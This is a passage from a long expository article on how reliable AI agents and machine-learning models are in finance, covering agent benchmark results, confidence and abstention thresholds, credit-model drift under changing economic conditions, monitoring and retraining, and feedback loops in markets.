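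In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the main results use only the other 26. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. In preprint-era results, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored higher on both accuracy and calibration when the faulty tasks were removed. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks, while its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 67.7% and 0.81 on the 26 sound ones.

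### Faults, rewording and broken rules

Agents coped well with technical faults in a fairly gentle test. Twelve of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, according to Princeton University. The test software interfered with one call in five, but the published code shows that it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Agents would have had to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the environment cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

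Rewording reduced accuracy more, although the meaning stayed the same. Only two of the 15 agents kept 95% of their accuracy, and the worst kept 76%. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where the airline's software allows only a narrow set of actions. On an open-ended question, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on whatever it finds.

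Across repeated runs, agents tended to use the same kinds of action in a different order. That makes an agent harder to audit even when the result is right, since a compliance officer can't check each run against one expected sequence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines changes in plan, chance and ambiguous instructions as possible causes of unreliable results. Ambiguous instructions are probably the easiest of the three for a firm to fix.

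Newer models broke fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation in every generation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule on about 6% of tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%, according to Arachne Mag. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. These rates are rough because there were only 26 tasks, but a bank would not accept anything close to them for unsupervised payments.

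### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The newest models made a clear jump in accuracy, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across both tests, the least accurate agent completed 17% of tasks and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most reliable agent completed 75% and scored 0.87.

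The comparison depends heavily on how the measures treat accuracy, which they are meant to exclude. An agent that fails a task every time scores as high on consistency as one that succeeds every time, and robustness measures only the accuracy an agent loses when conditions change. An agent can therefore fail far less often and hardly improve its score. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that model. GPT-5.5, released two years later, has an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.83.

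Those scores imply that GPT-5.5 is much less likely than Claude 3 Haiku to fail a task it has just completed. If each task's observed success rate is its true rate, the chance was about 5% for GPT-5.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. Subtracting the consistency score from 1 and dividing by four gives the average of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on a task. This is the chance that one run succeeds and the next fails, and dividing it by the accuracy gives the percentages above.

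Robustness also limited how much the overall score could rise, because it makes up a third of that score and was high from the start. The agent that completed 17% of tasks already scored 0.92 for robustness.

Predictability has the opposite problem, since it can rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at telling when it has failed. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would have a Brier-based score of 0.35 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores were 0.38 and 0.84. Much of the apparent improvement on τ-bench could therefore have come from higher accuracy, which brought results closer to confidence that had always been high.

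The results support the claim that agents fail much less often than they did, but that the remaining failures are not much easier to foresee. This claim is narrower than the headline, and Rabanser and colleagues accept part of it. In their blog post on the preprint, they describe accuracy as how often agents fail and reliability as how they fail, and note that a straight-line trend would bring perfect reliability within three years. They doubt that the trend will stay straight, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

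An agent that is accurate enough must also be consistent. One that succeeds on 93% of runs has an outcome consistency of at least 0.74, however its failures are spread. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in that range, using five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rerun the code behind scientific papers. The more accurate agents were also the more consistent. The team of 14 included all six researchers from the original study. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that build video games, ranking agents by success on a single attempt gave nearly the same order as ranking them by success on all five attempts, with a correlation of 0.90. Success rates were still about 31 percentage points lower when agents had to succeed on all five attempts rather than at least one.

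A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, recommended the study but objected to the equal weights in its overall score, because in financial services a broken rule does far more harm than uneven computing costs. The reviewer also noted that the tests are general-purpose, that nobody had established how reliable the AI judge was, and that measures that rise and fall together may count the same quality twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the weighting problem by keeping the measures separate. It also has firms set a minimum acceptable result for each measure before testing, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards.

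### When an agent should pass a case on

An agent that would fail on 5% of cases can still be useful if it passes those cases to a person. Abstention means declining to act, or handing over a case, when confidence is too low. The engineer C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstention in 1970, in work on pattern recognition.

Suppose that a wrong action costs L, that passing a case to a person costs C, and that the person always gets it right. If the agent acts with probability p of being right, its errors cost (1 − p)L on average. It should act only when this is less than C, which means when

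p > 1 − C/L

If people also make mistakes at a rate e, the threshold falls to 1 − C/L − e, because handing a case to a person no longer removes all the risk.

Suppose a card company receives 1,000 refund requests, a wrong decision costs it $100, and a staff review costs $20. A review is then worth its cost when the agent's confidence in its decision is below 80%. Two agents, both perfectly calibrated, would each decide 900 of the requests correctly without review.

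| Agent's stated confidence | Cases passed to staff | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 1,000 | 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 98% on 800 and 58% on 200 | 200 | 16 | $5,600 |

The agents differ only in discrimination. The one that always reports 90% gives the company no way to choose which cases to review, and reviewing them all would cost $20,000. Its discrimination score is 0.5, the same as guessing. The other agent scores 0.86, meaning a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure 86% of the time, with ties counted as half.

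Poor calibration is easier to repair. If the better agent reported 99% and 85% for the same two groups of cases, its confidence would never fall below the threshold, and the company would review nothing. But the company could look up how often the agent had been right at each level of confidence and move the threshold to 90%. This works only while past cases remain a fair guide to new ones. No threshold helps with an agent that reports the same confidence every time.

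Agents have improved less at discrimination, which abstention depends on, than at calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, Claude models in particular, estimate their overall success rate better than earlier ones. On GAIA, however, discrimination has stagnated or got worse. On τ-bench the evidence conflicts. The discrimination score rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2, in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. Yet when the researchers removed the tasks on which each agent was least confident, most agents' accuracy improved no more than it would have by chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. GPT-5.5 failed the equivalent of about five of the 26 tasks, which is very few failures for measuring discrimination.

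The agents in the study by Nadgir and colleagues were underconfident, succeeding in 93% of runs but reporting an average confidence of 32%. Under the card company's threshold, such agents would send most of their work to staff unnecessarily. Moving the threshold would not have helped, because none of the five agents distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Their confidence fell as they ran into more errors in their software tools, but those errors were unrelated to whether the task succeeded.

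Models do better in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of confidence. The average squared gap between confidence and result (lower is better) was 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.105 for a human tester. Opus 4.6 answered 76% of questions correctly and would have scored 0.18 if it had reported 76% confidence every time, so its confidence clearly helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.156, only slightly better than the 0.163 it would have scored by always reporting its average success rate. The τ-bench result is probably the better guide for finance, because airline refunds are closer to a bank's work than general questions are.

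A bank would also need a useful warning before a payment goes through. The agents in these studies rated their confidence after finishing the task, when a refund would already have reached the customer. A score given before the payment could be better or worse than one given afterwards.

Firms can discourage abstention by how they measure performance. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that common measures, such as the share of tasks an agent completes, make an agent look worse when it asks questions, even when the questions are necessary. Judged by the share of tasks completed, the card company's better agent, which completes only 800 of the 1,000 requests, ranks below the one that costs the company $4,400 more.

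## How models fail when economic conditions change

A confidence threshold, like every other number a model learns from records, works only while past cases remain a good guide to new ones. When the economy changes, a credit model's default probabilities can become wrong while looking as precise as before, so the lender may discover the error only through its losses.

### From past data to new errors

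A lender builds a credit model from past loans whose outcomes it knows. Software adjusts the model until its predictions fit those loans well, and the lender tests it on other loans from the same years. A good result shows that the model works for similar borrowers under the conditions of those years. The lender then uses the model on new applicants, who will repay or default under conditions that no record covers yet.

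Let P be the distribution of the old data and Q that of the new data. Let L_P(x) be the model's average loss on applicants with inputs x under the old conditions, and L_Q(x) the same average under the new ones. "Loss" can mean money or any other penalty for a wrong prediction. Adding up over all possible inputs gives

expected loss on old data = Σ P(x) L_P(x)

expected loss on new data = Σ Q(x) L_Q(x)

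Training reduces the expected loss on old data. The lender pays the expected loss on new data, which is higher by

Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] L_P(x) + Σ Q(x) [L_Q(x) − L_P(x)]

The part before the plus sign is the effect of changed inputs, such as more applicants of a kind the model already handled badly. The part after it is the effect of concept shift, when people with the same inputs start to repay at a different rate than before.

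### What reweighting can and cannot correct

If only the inputs have changed, the lender can estimate its new losses from old loans. It gives each old loan the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

so that types of applicant who have become more common count for more. Suppose a lender has records of 900 borrowers with long credit histories, of whom 5% defaulted, and 100 with short histories, of whom 15% defaulted. The overall default rate was 6%. If half of new applicants have short histories, each old short-history loan gets a weight of 5 and each long-history loan a weight of 0.56. The weighted default rate is 10%, which is the right forecast for the new mix. The lender can use the same weights to retrain the model.

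Reweighting makes the forecast less precise, because the forecast for half of the new borrowers now depends on 15 old defaults. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted loans carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the lender had never lent to people with short histories, reweighting could not make up for the missing records.

The method also depends on each type of borrower defaulting at the same rate as before. Suppose two economies send a lender identical applications, but 15% of borrowers with short histories will default in one, as in the past, and 30% will in the other. Until borrowers repay or default, the lender's records are the same in both economies, so it cannot use them to work out which one it is in. Correcting for this kind of change, called concept shift, requires new outcomes or an outside assumption about how behaviour has changed.

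Once outcomes are known, reweighting can help explain why a credit model's performance declined. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes first checking whether changes in the mix of borrowers and their inputs account for the decline, then attributing whatever remains to concept shift.

A change in the base rate can sometimes show up earlier. Suppose a model has always flagged 60% of future defaulters and 20% of future repayers. With a default rate of 8%, it flags 23.2% of applicants. If it starts flagging 25.6%, the default rate has probably risen to 14%, provided that defaulters and repayers still look as they used to when they apply. A wave of layoffs six months after the loans were made breaks that condition, because it causes borrowers whose applications looked ordinary to default.

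### How a small error turns profit into loss

Suppose a lender earns $80 when a borrower repays and loses $600 when one defaults. If the probability of default is p, the average profit per loan is

80(1 − p) − 600p = 80 − 680p

The lender breaks even when the chance of default is 80/680, or 11.8%. A borrower with an 8% chance of default earns the lender $25.60 on average. If 14% of such borrowers default instead, the lender loses an average of $15.20 per borrower.

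The table applies the same proportional rise in the odds of default to safer and riskier borrowers.

| Predicted default rate | Expected profit per loan | Actual default rate | Actual profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $52.80 | 7.2% | $30.80 |
| 8% | $25.60 | 14% | −$15.20 |
| 11% | $5.20 | 18.8% | −$47.77 |

The ranking of borrowers is unchanged, so a lender that monitored only how well the model ranks them would see nothing wrong. If the lender knew how far the odds of default had risen, it could keep the model and lower its cutoff for lending from a predicted default rate of 11.8% to 6.6%.

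A lender needs few outcomes to notice that its model underestimates defaults, but it has to wait for them. Among 100 borrowers with a true default rate of 8%, 14 or more would default by chance only about 3% of the time. If the lender makes 1,000 loans a month to borrowers rated at 8% and learns each loan's outcome after a year, it will have made another 12,000 loans by the time the first outcomes arrive. It loses about $182,000 on those loans instead of earning the $307,000 it expected.

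### Tests on later loans and payments

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The study trained three kinds of model on loans made in 2013 and tested them on loans made in 2016. It used AUC, another name for the discrimination score used for agents, to measure how well the models ranked loans by risk. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best model scored 0.652 on other loans from 2013 and 0.659 on loans from 2016. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' probabilities were wrong by seven to eight percentage points on average.

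Multiplying every borrower's odds by a single factor reduced that error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. But Shoeibi and colleagues chose the factor using the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had in 2016. They also could not tell why defaults had risen. The public data leave out loans that were still running, which can distort the default rate for recent years even if borrowers have not changed.

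Models sometimes get worse at ranking borrowers by risk. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) found that all three models it tested ranked later borrowers somewhat less well, although the best model remained the best.

Fraud models have declined much more. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a model's AUC fell from 0.977 in validation to 0.853 in a later period. Its average precision, which depends heavily on how many of its top-ranked alerts are real, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Illicit transactions had also become rarer, which lowers precision even when a model ranks cases as well as before.

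*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked detectors of unusual payments over four successive periods and found that a measure of their precision fell by between 45% and 49%. When precision fell most steeply, the share of payments that were fraudulent fell only from 3.49% to 3.13%, too little to explain most of the drop. The detectors were weak from the start, so these percentages may not apply to a large bank's system.

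### Mortgage models in 2008 and 2020

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) tested models on a much harsher change. The models learned from mortgages from 2004 and 2005 that were owned or guaranteed by Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from American lenders. The test loans were from 2007 to 2009. Tan observed each loan for a year, then recorded whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind in the next two years. By this measure, 1.3% of borrowers from 2004 defaulted, compared with 9.8% of those from 2007. A lender would have waited three years for a full set of outcomes.

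To account for changes in the economy, Tan added the unemployment rate and the growth of house prices to the model as ordinary inputs. This improved its ranking of loans from the same years as the training data but slightly worsened its ranking of the crisis loans. The model had learned its rules from loans that covered unemployment rates between 4.4% and 5.6%, and those rules did not carry over to the crisis, when the rate reached 10%.

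The same two series helped when Tan used them to change how the model summarised each borrower's payment history. AUC rose by 0.015 to 0.021 on the crisis loans, and by 0.006 to 0.013 when Tan repeated the test on loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company. Most of the gain came from putting loans from different years on a common scale of risk, and little came from ranking borrowers better within a year. The method is promising, but the gains are small compared with a sevenfold rise in defaults.

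Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, used records of 538,942 Freddie Mac mortgages to forecast defaults one year ahead for every year from 2008 to 2022, retraining each model annually on all earlier years. The models ranked loans by default risk well around 2008, but all of them, both traditional linear models and newer ones built from decision trees, did much worse in the pandemic recession of 2020. Kündig and Sigrist conclude that lockdowns caused defaults in a different way than ordinary conditions or the previous crisis had.

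Government relief may also have changed what a default meant. A law passed in March 2020 let many American homeowners pause their payments, so a borrower three months behind might have been using the programme instead of heading for foreclosure. Tan cautions that this relief distorted the default records. Unemployment peaked at 14.8%, but the recorded default rate on mortgages made in 2020 was only 0.68%, slightly lower than for 2015 and 2016 mortgages. A model that predicted a surge in defaults because unemployment had risen would have been badly wrong.

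About 35% of the British banks that responded to a Bank of England survey in 2020 said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Customers who had always shopped in person moved online within weeks, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2020 that such changes in behaviour were disrupting fraud-detection algorithms. Published error rates from before and after the change are scarce.

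### Zillow's home-buying losses

The American property website Zillow used software to forecast what homes would sell for, bought them, made light repairs and tried to resell them within months. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It then reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. In November it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

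That explanation puts most of the blame on changing conditions. House prices had been rising exceptionally fast, and the rise slowed during the summer. But people familiar with the company told *The Wall Street Journal* that managers, anxious to catch up with its rival Opendoor, had deliberately offered well above the market value estimated by the software and Zillow's own analysts. If so, the model's forecasts were only part of the problem.

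Opendoor faced the same market in 2021 and had no comparable write-down that quarter, which suggests that Zillow was partly responsible for its own losses. A year later, after mortgage rates had more than doubled, Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter. Buying thousands of homes based on a price forecast was therefore risky even for a firm that had handled 2021 better. Homeowners add to the risk because they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a buyer whose estimates are right on average will still overpay for the homes it buys.

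### Monitoring for drift

Lenders cannot wait years to find out whether a model still works, so they also monitor its inputs and scores. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides applicants into bands, for example by income or credit score, and compares the share in each band when it built the model, pᵢ, with the share now, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is zero when nothing has changed. In the earlier example, 90% of borrowers had long credit histories and 10% had short ones. A change to 80% and 20% gives a PSI of 0.08, and a change to 50% each gives 0.88. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is harmless and one above 0.25 calls for investigation. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), for example, treats a value above 0.25 as meaningful drift.

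These cut-offs are conventions, and small bands can trigger them. If a band shrinks from 5% of applicants to 0.05%, perhaps because the lender has dropped a product, that band alone adds 0.23 to the index. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that this effect can cause false alarms and shows how to turn the index into a statistical test that accounts for chance variation.

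Statistical refinements cannot make the PSI detect concept shift, because its formula does not include outcomes. In the loan example, the default rate among borrowers with a predicted rate of 8% could rise to 14% while the PSI stayed at zero. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a debt-collection model whose scored population may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay. The PSI can also raise a false alarm, as when an advertising campaign pushes it above 0.25 without making any prediction less accurate.

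Some monitoring systems combine several early signs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tests one that tracks inputs, scores and the model's uncertainty before true outcomes are known. Its tests used artificial drift, so they cannot show how much warning a lender would get in a real downturn. Early missed payments, which Upstart watches, are more direct evidence because they are the start of the outcome.

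### Retraining

Retraining on recent data can correct concept shift once the lender knows which loans defaulted. But the newest loans with known outcomes have to resemble the loans the lender is about to make, so economic conditions have to stay fairly stable for longer than outcomes take to appear.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared ways of updating a model on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. A model trained on loans from before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 0.608 from 2010 to 2018. Retraining every year on the previous three years of loans raised the average to 0.661. Adjusting the old model's probabilities each year, without retraining, made them more accurate but did not improve how well the model ranked the loans.

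The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The study assumes that a lender knows the outcomes of last year's loans, but LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years. LendingClub was also small before 2010, so some of the gain may have come from more data rather than newer data. In the fraud study, retraining improved a combined measure of missed fraud and false alarms by 6% to 10% compared with no updates, but performance still declined from period to period.

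A lender also has to choose how far back its training data should go. A short window adapts quickly but contains few defaults, while a long one includes data from conditions that no longer apply. Even a large, recent shock can distort forecasts. After the 2020 spike in defaults entered the training data, all the models Kündig and Sigrist tested forecast very high worst-case losses for 2021. The overestimates were largest for the two models designed to track changes over time.

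Retraining works best where outcomes are known quickly. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) studied credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand to hold a risky bond, in China from 2020 to 2022. Models retrained on a moving six-month window predicted spreads better than a traditional credit-rating model did, despite the pandemic. A bond's spread can be observed every trading day, whereas a mortgage lender might wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay.

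### Conformal prediction

A firm could instead ask for a range around each prediction. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, produces ranges that contain the true answer with a chosen probability. It works with any model, because a poor model gets wider ranges.

Suppose a company wants ranges that contain a home's sale price 90% of the time. It takes 999 past sales that the model did not learn from and measures the gap between each estimate and the actual price. It sorts the gaps from smallest to largest and finds the 900th, which might be $30,000. The range for the next home is the model's estimate plus or minus $30,000. If the next sale is just like the others, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In general, for n past cases and an allowed miss rate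 of α, the company uses the gap in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. A fall in the market violates this condition. If the estimation errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and every price then drops by $20,000, the ranges will contain only about 70% of sale prices. Nearly all the other homes will sell for less than the bottom of their range.

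Extensions weaken the requirement. Weighting past cases, as in the lending example, can restore the guarantee when only the inputs have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen the ranges after a miss and narrow them after a success. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ the rate used to set the current range, the next one is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

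where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. Over a long period the actual miss rate approaches α however the data change. But the method has to learn each outcome before it can react, and the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A lender could meet a 90% target over ten years with most of its misses in the same terrible six months.

### Trust earned in calm years

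Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argue that AI's good performance in normal times can make it more dangerous in a crisis. They accept that it suits day-to-day work such as fraud control and routine risk management, where similar events recur and people discover mistakes quickly. They worry about its use in preventing financial crises and losses large enough to ruin a bank or pension fund.

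They argue first that data on crises is scarce. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from earlier ones in important details. The American stock market lost about $600 billion on one day in October 1987, with almost no effect on the wider economy. Losses on subprime mortgages, the risky home loans at the centre of the 2008 crisis, would have been less than $300 billion even if half the borrowers had defaulted. The 2008 losses did far more damage because they exposed links between institutions that nobody had anticipated. A model trained on earlier crises would probably have missed those links too.

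Trust, meanwhile, builds up in the years between crises. An AI system does well at small tasks, saves money and takes on larger ones. The people who used to do the work leave or lose practice, and the firm may take more risk because its risks seem well controlled. When a crisis comes, the system is responsible for decisions that its record never tested. (Similar systems may also sell the same assets at once, which makes the crisis worse.)

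A good record proves little about how a model would handle a crisis. If crises strike at random in an average of one year in 43, a firm has a 79% chance of going ten years without one and would have to wait about 30 years for an even chance of seeing at least one. A model that would collapse in a crisis could therefore have the same perfect ten-year record as one that would cope.

Most credit and fraud models do the day-to-day work that Daníelsson and colleagues consider suitable for AI. In a speech, Daníelsson (2023) rated fraud checks as having ample data and small consequences, and global crises as having almost no data and very severe consequences. But the division is less clear for lending. A lender may have data on a million loans that covers only one or two recessions, and each recession affects all its loans at the same time. The mortgage results for 2020 support the claim that each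 crisis differs, since those models had the whole of the 2008 crisis in their training data and still ranked borrowers badly.

### Do people and older models do any better?

People also fail to foresee crises. Loungani's *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001) found that economists predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies relied on both human analysts and older statistical models. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that one of these agencies, Moody's, had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

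Simpler models have no clear advantage. In Kündig and Sigrist's tests, the linear models lost accuracy in 2020 along with the more complex ones. In the earlier crisis, they did worse than the tree-based models. They overestimated total losses in 2009 and underestimated them in 2010, while some tree-based forecasts were almost $1 billion closer to the actual losses. A bank that went back to an older model for safety could have made larger errors, although those errors would have been easier to explain.

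In an earlier draft, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019) concede that human risk managers also miss unforeseen dangers. They argue that people respond better once the danger appears, because they can draw on history and on knowledge from other fields. For example, authorities managed the financial crisis at the outbreak of war in 1914 although they had never seen one like it. They also describe how the Federal Reserve worried about inflation while banks failed in the Great Depression. These cases show that people can adapt to a new situation, but not how often they do. A loan officer who heard about the first lockdowns could at least stop lending that day, but a model that received only application forms could not.

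Models trained on a wider range of conditions might also adapt better. Tan's method helped less when the model was trained only on loans made in 2004, a year with too little economic variation to show how conditions affect defaults. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, the detector trained on the last of the four periods had the highest precision in all four, apparently because that period contained a broader mix of fraud. A bank could not have used that detector in the earlier periods, because the training data did not exist yet.

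In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli and colleagues (2024) trained a model on artificial datasets whose patterns changed over time, so that it could learn how relationships tend to shift. Across 18 test datasets, its average AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786 for the strongest alternative. These results do not show that the model would cope with a financial crisis, which may involve a kind of change its designers did not think to simulate.

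Large language models are trained on accounts of far more crises than any lender has lived through, and they can process news that credit models don't use. It is hard to test whether this helps by using past crises, because the training data may include how those crises ended. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, warn that AI systems give confident advice even on questions for which they have little or no relevant data. A bank that used one in a new kind of crisis would therefore need evidence of its accuracy other than how confident its advice sounded.

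## How markets change in response to the models that trade in them

A trading model can change the market data it relies on, whereas a recession changes a lender's data whether or not the lender uses a model. Suppose a model learns that shares in companies with rising sales tend to gain over the following month. Its owner and other firms with similar models buy those shares early, and the price rises in a day instead of a month. The next model trains on records in which the slow gain has shrunk or disappeared.

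### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this loop into mathematical form. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

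PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Here θ appears twice, because new settings change both the predictions and the cases. A firm that retrains fits each new model to the data that the last one brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

If retraining gives back the same model, that model is performatively stable. Whether repeated retraining gets there depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The other two describe the loss: β limits how quickly its slope can change, and γ is the least curvature it has. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining is certain to settle if

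ε < γ/β

In other words, the data must not react too strongly to the model. If they do, retraining can go on forever without settling.

Suppose a signal is worth $10 on each block of shares when nobody trades on it, and each $1 of forecast gain attracts enough trading to reduce the actual gain by b dollars. A forecast of θ dollars then produces an actual gain of 10 − bθ dollars, which becomes the next forecast. If the model minimises squared error, β equals γ and ε equals b, so the condition is b < 1.

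| Gain used up per $1 forecast (b) | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10, $5, $7.50, $6.25, settling at $6.67 |
| $1.00 | $10, $0, $10, $0, without end |
| $1.20 | $10, −$2, $12.40, −$4.88, with growing swings |

When b is $1, retraining makes the gain repeatedly disappear and return. The first forecast attracts so much trading that the gain vanishes. The retrained model then forecasts no gain, so the traders leave and the gain comes back.

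A stable model can still do harm. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose a borrower has a 6% chance of default at the normal rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the true risk by half a point. The stable prediction is 12%, because it adds six points to the original 6% risk. The bank would see 12% of such borrowers default and conclude that the model was accurate, although its pricing had caused half of the defaults.

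The problem is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces it to work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s on whether a public forecast can come true when people react to it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the Lucas critique, that a relationship estimated under one set of policy rules may fail under another because people change their behaviour when the rules change.

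### How far published signals fade

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much the returns from a trading signal fall once other investors know about it. They took 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict which stocks would outperform. Compared with the original studies, returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower in data those studies had not used and 58% lower after publication.

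The 26% drop is an upper limit on statistical bias, which arises because researchers try many variables and tend to publish the ones that worked, some only by luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Two other results fit that explanation: the signals with the highest original returns faded most, and returns stayed higher among stocks that were risky and hard to trade, where the signals would be expensive to exploit.

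Jacobs and Müller, in *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), studied 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found that the signals' returns declined reliably after publication only in the United States. The American rate of decay therefore does not apply everywhere. Trading may be cheaper in the United States, or more funds may be looking for the same signals.

Better statistics can reduce the bias, but they cannot show how much a signal will fade once people trade on it, because past prices come from a time when few did. According to a 2013 draft of the study, a signal's returns also became more closely correlated with those of other published signals after it was published, presumably because the same investors were trading on all of them.

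### Similar models selling together in August 2007

Quantitative funds, which choose investments by statistical rules, suffered sudden losses in the second week of August 2007. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. It lost 6.9% in three days, whereas in 2006 its returns had typically varied by about half a percentage point a day. With the borrowing they considered typical, the loss would have been about 27%. The American market as a whole rose on the first two of those days, and the strategy recovered most of its loss on the fourth day.

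Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. That pushed down stocks other quantitative funds owned and pushed up stocks they had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused more losses. The quick rebound supports this account, since price changes caused by news about the companies would not have reversed within a week. But the account is still an inference from simulated trades.

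Fading signals had made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep up their profits. If a fund has $1 billion of its own money and $8 billion of holdings, a 5% loss on the holdings leaves it with $600 million of its own money and $7.6 billion of holdings. To get back to a ratio of eight to one, it has to sell $2.8 billion of its holdings into a falling market.

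If each 1% fall in price leads to sales that push the price down by another r%, the falls add up to

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − r)

A 1% fall becomes 2% when r is 0.5 and 5% when r is 0.8. The value of r rises when more investors hold the same assets, borrow more or follow similar selling rules. None of this requires AI, and the funds of 2007 mostly used much simpler models than today's.

### A game of running or staying

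In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game to study how AI could make crises worse. Each player is a financial institution that receives information about the state of the system and chooses to stay or run, for example by selling assets or withdrawing funding. Staying is profitable if most others stay. When many run, those that remain bear the losses, so each exit gives the others another reason to run.

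A simplified game with invented figures shows how this works. A firm that stays gains $2 million if the system survives and loses $8 million if it collapses. A firm that runs loses $1 million either way. If p is the probability of collapse, the firm runs when

2(1 − p) − 8p < −1

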